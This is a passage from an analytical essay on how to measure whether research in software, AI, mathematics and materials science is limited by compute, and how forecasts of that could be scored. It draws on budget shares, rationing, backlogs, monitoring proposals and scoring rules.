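The share of tasks is easier to estimate. Jones points to PaperBench, a benchmark that divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best AI system tested at the time completed 21% of them. Newer models would do better, and replication is only one part of research. But the method could work in any field where researchers can agree on a list of tasks.

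The list should include work that neither AI nor people do, such as the work of microscopes, telescopes and particle accelerators, which Jones counts as "machines". If AI could do only half of the machine tasks in a field where machines account for a third of the budget, infinitely productive AI would speed up progress by just 44%.

### Giving some teams more compute

The sign that best matches the definition of compute-limited is that a group's output rises strongly when it gets more compute but keeps the same staff. To check for this, researchers would need to record each team's compute, staff and accepted results, and compare the gain from extra compute with the gains from other inputs.

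Existing records could easily mislead, because managers tend to give compute to the teams they expect to do well. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore suggest that AI laboratories randomise how much labour and compute each team gets, though they acknowledge that this would be expensive. Varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour would be cheaper.

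The experiment might have to be very large. In Greenblatt's formula for AI research, doubling compute speeds up progress by 37%, and doubling research labour speeds it up by 46%. Suppose these effects also hold for single teams, and that teams' output otherwise varies by a factor of about 1.65 in either direction. Forty teams with extra compute and forty without would usually be enough to show that compute helps. Showing that labour helps more would take about 800 teams in each group, because the two effects are similar. An experiment of realistic size could therefore identify a field that is strongly limited by one input, but not one where the two inputs matter about equally.

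Cunningham and colleagues' cheapest suggestion is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers expected 1.1 times the progress from doubling either one but twice the progress from doubling both, adding more of one input would be nearly useless without more of the other. Their answers could be badly wrong, though. The developers in METR's early trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

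### Compute's share of the budget

A laboratory's financial accounts can partly replace the experiment. If the laboratory spends its money well, the last $1,000 spent on compute buys as much research as the last $1,000 spent on salaries, because otherwise it could get more research by moving money from one to the other. So if it spends $6 million on compute and $3 million on salaries, 10% more compute adds twice as much research as 10% more staff.

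Cunningham and colleagues use the exact version of this rule. If doubling every input doubles research output, an input's share of the budget equals its elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when that input grows by 1%. By this test, a field is compute-limited when compute takes a larger share of its budget than any other input. A growing compute share shows only that the field is moving toward being compute-limited.

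Jones reports that about two-thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries goes to labour, and much of the rest pays for buildings and materials, so the typical field is limited by people. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training AI models. If compute accounts for most of the remainder, it would be the largest input.

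The rule works only where someone can move money between inputs. A university department often can't spend a vacant post's salary on processor time, and a national computing centre may supply compute that never appears in the department's budget. If managers misjudge what compute is worth, the shares will reflect their error.

According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), compute's share of a company's spending can also rise because chips become more expensive, or because the company starts a larger training run or wastes compute. The paper recommends also recording how the company divides its compute among uses. If the company uses more compute to run AI for its own researchers, relative to what it uses for customers, that is better evidence that AI is taking over research tasks.

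Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on this. OpenAI did report in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The significance of that growth depends heavily on whether the share rose from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

### Queues, rationing and sudden changes

Researchers who lack compute have to wait or compete for it. A laboratory could record how long jobs wait, which requests for compute it refuses, and how many projects have staff but no processors. These shortages are a sign that the field is becoming compute-limited if they stop good projects that people are available to run.

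AI companies ration compute. The Wall Street Journal's *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back the AI researcher Noam Shazeer. Less than two years later, Google cut the compute for one of his teams in favour of another project, and he soon left for OpenAI. Google was clearly short of compute, but the $2.7 billion suggests that exceptional researchers were scarce too.

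Queues for compute are weaker evidence than they look, because people will queue for almost anything useful that is free. Their length also depends on how compute is allocated. Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* (October 2026) describes how a research institute tries to shorten waits by giving projects time budgets and fair shares of its AI chips. If that works, the queue will shrink without the institute adding chips. A better measure would be how much of their own budget researchers would spend on another hour of compute.

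An industry-wide shortage can also hide surpluses at individual companies. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cites brokers who say some start-ups appear to have rented more servers than they can use. A laboratory with idle chips is not limited by compute unless those chips are unsuitable for its work.

Sudden changes in access to compute come closer to an experiment. When a new cluster opens, a supplier fails, or a funder cancels a grant of processor time, researchers can check whether output changes soon afterwards. Losing 30% of its compute should cut a group's output by about 15% if the elasticity of output to compute is 0.45, but by less than 4% if the elasticity is 0.1.

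To isolate the effect of a change in compute access on a research group, an analyst should compare the group with similar groups whose access did not change, and allow for the time a project takes. A new cluster often comes with new money and staff, so an unexpected loss of access is usually more informative than a planned increase.

### Accepted results and growing piles

One sign that a field is becoming compute-limited is that accepted results rise with spending on compute. A rise in attempts is weak evidence, because more compute nearly always produces more of them. Each field needs its own standard of acceptance. A change to a program might count if it is still in use after six months, a proof if Lean accepts it against a trusted statement, and a material if an independent laboratory confirms it. The record should include failures, and the standard has to stay fixed, because a company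 can double its accepted code by approving changes with less care.

Chan and colleagues propose that companies check apparent gains in output by randomly sampling AI-generated work, such as code changes and analyses of experiments, and recording what kind of review each sample received, what defects emerged and when. If defects become more common under the same level of review, part of the apparent gain is not real. Reviewers may be better at catching human mistakes than AI mistakes, which would weaken this check.

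If unreviewed code, unchecked results or untested hypotheses pile up before a later step, that step is probably the limit. But the backlog can also grow because AI produces large numbers of ideas that are not worth testing. A field could find out by processing a random sample of the backlog. If the sample turns out nearly as well as the work that people chose to process, the field is losing good results for lack of reviewers or laboratory time. If nearly everything in the sample is worthless, the backlog is little evidence of what limits the field.

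Chan and colleagues suggest using software to record how much time researchers spend writing code, designing experiments or reviewing AI's work. A steady shift towards reviewing would suggest that human attention is becoming the bottleneck. They also warn against expecting staff numbers to fall as AI improves. Until AI can do everything, it may make the remaining human work more valuable, so laboratories could keep hiring.

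A field with a backlog of work awaiting review could still become compute-limited later. If AI learns to review reliably, more compute will clear the backlog.

### Four fields compared

In the first five rows of this table, "present" is evidence for a compute limit. In the last row it is evidence against one.

| Sign | Ordinary software | AI research | Mathematics | Materials science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
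| Output rises strongly with compute at constant staffing | Absent: 10% more AI spending went with about 1.7% more code changes | Unmeasured: estimates of how well researchers can replace compute conflict | Present for proofs: AI solves more conjectures with more compute and no extra staff, if new problems are available | Absent in the newer A-Lab, where furnace space caps output |
| Compute takes a growing share of budgets | Present: monthly spending on one AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer, still far below a salary | Present: Whitfill and Wu found a growing share | Unmeasured: departments don't publish comparable figures | Unmeasured: published campaign costs leave out wages and robots |
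| Researchers queue for compute or ration it | Absent at the company studied, which set no limit on tokens | Present: Google moved compute from one team to another, as Clark and colleagues report | Unmeasured: the spending caps in published tests were the testers' choice | Unmeasured: surveys ask about experiments and data, not queues for processors |
| Sudden changes in access soon change output | Unmeasured | Unmeasured: at Anthropic, research compute and AI's help probably grew together | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |
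| Accepted results rise with spending, not just attempts | Absent: coding activity rose by up to 180%, releases by 30% | Unmeasured: laboratories don't publish results per dollar | Present: tenfold budgets raised the share of OEIS conjectures solved by about ten points | Absent: AI has predicted millions of stable structures, and laboratories have made several hundred |
| Contrary sign: work piles up at another step | Present: code changes grew 3.1-fold and reviewers 1.5-fold | Unmeasured: Anthropic redacted details of its bottlenecks | Absent for correctness where Lean can check; unmeasured for understanding | Present: 41% of scientists surveyed across fields reported more untested hypotheses |

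Some of these entries rest on a single company or laboratory, though the evidence for software and materials science is consistent across most rows. In mathematics, the signs apply to proofs that a computer can check, and mathematicians who counted understanding as the field's output would need different records. For AI research, the case for a compute limit depends on budgets and rationing, which reflect what managers believe about compute.

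The row on sudden changes is empty, though it may be the easiest to fill. Computing centres already have data on when their machines failed and which groups were using them, so someone could check whether those groups' output changed afterwards.

### Existing proposals for monitoring

Companies could fill in most of the unmeasured entries for AI research from accounts they already keep. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research, and rate compute's share of research spending as highly feasible to measure. How a company divides its compute is commercially sensitive, so they suggest that governments collect such figures confidentially and perhaps publish industry-wide totals.

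Many of these measures lag behind events, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. AI could automate nearly every task while one human activity, such as choosing research directions, still limited the pace of research. Automating that last activity would barely change the measures but could greatly speed up progress.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. Some participants expected AI research to accelerate and others expected it to level off, and each side could explain away evidence for the other. For example, when models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, those expecting a plateau could blame a lack of general intelligence, while those expecting acceleration could blame a fault in the software tools that would soon disappear. Toner and colleagues still favour collecting more data. The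 indicators they list include how laboratories divide spending among staff, compute and AI agents, but they rate direct measures of research progress as more feasible and more valuable. A forecaster would need both kinds of data to find out whether compute is the limit.

Toner and colleagues also warn that strict disclosure laws could make companies more guarded about what they now tell governments informally. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and that an independent auditor verify the figures. Its example separates compute used for customers, making AI more capable, other research and safeguards, and also counts idle chips.

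They would then have companies move compute away from making AI more capable. They roughly estimate that capping that use at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. The cap is intended for safety, but it would also provide the missing evidence on sudden changes in access to compute. If progress barely slowed, other inputs would have to matter more than compute.

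These proposals all concern AI research. Mathematicians and materials scientists would have to decide for themselves what to record, and they would have less trouble with trade secrets.

### How to test the forecasts

Forecasts of compute limitation based on cost curves have so far been too vague to score. To test the method properly, forecasters would first need to publish their definition of compute-limited, their measure of output and their standard for an accepted result. A forecaster who chose these afterwards could nearly always find some measure by which the prediction came true. People with no stake in the forecast should judge the results, using problems that could not have been in the AI's training data.

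The forecaster would then make two predictions for each field:

- the full cost of an accepted result on several future dates, including failed attempts and checking
- the probability that compute will have become the field's most important input by each date

The price forecast and the forecast of compute limitation should be scored separately, because the price could fall on schedule while people or furnaces still limited the field. In that case, the cost curve would have predicted the price correctly, but the inference from price to compute limitation would have failed. The forecaster should make that inference explicit by publishing the formula behind it. For Jones's formula, that means stating the share of tasks AI will do and the strength of bottlenecks. A second forecast that holds the share of tasks constant would show how much the price curve can predict by itself.

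A forecast based on Wright's law also needs a measure of cumulative production and, unlike the solar hindcasts, a prediction of its growth.

Each price forecast needs an error range, and the scoring should reward ranges that are narrow and right. If m is the forecast for the logarithm of the price, σ its standard deviation and x the logarithm of the actual price, a suitable score is

score = −log(σ) − (x − m)² / (2σ²)

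A higher score is better. Suppose a cost curve predicts $10 with a standard deviation of a factor of 2, and a panel of experts predicts $20 with a standard deviation of a factor of 5. If the actual price is $12, the curve scores 0.33 and the experts score −0.53. If it is $40, the curve scores −1.63 and the experts score −0.57. The curve's narrower range raises its score when the price is close to its prediction but lowers it when the price is far off.

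The obvious alternative to Wright's law is a simple time trend fitted to the same data. If Wright's law doesn't predict more accurately than the trend, data on production add nothing to the forecast. A prediction of no change would also be worth scoring, especially for compute's share of the budget, which could rise or fall.

The other alternative is to collect expert judgement, as METR did with the Forecasting Research Institute in a 2025 pilot study. Eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in pace, defined as any two-year period before 2029 seeing as large a relative increase in "effective compute" as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines physical computing power with better algorithms.

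The median forecast was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. When they were asked to assume that AI could outperform people on month-long, open-ended research projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, so most of their disagreement was about whether AI would reach that ability. Conditional questions like this could separate disagreement about AI's future abilities from disagreement about bottlenecks. But some participants seem to have understood the terms differently, even though they were carefully defined.

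A single yes-or-no event isn't enough to tell which group forecasts better, because either could get the better score by luck. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better. If the tripling doesn't happen, a forecast of 8% scores 0.006 and a forecast of 20% scores 0.04. If it does happen, they score 0.85 and 0.64.

Four fields are also too few to show that the cost curve predicts better than the time trend. If the two were equally good, the cost curve would still do better in all four fields about one time in 16. A useful test would cover dozens of narrower tasks, such as proving a certain class of theorem or finding stable compounds of one type, and repeat the forecasts every year. Even then, a single new model could change the price of every task at once, so fifty forecasts might provide little more information than a handful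 of independent ones.
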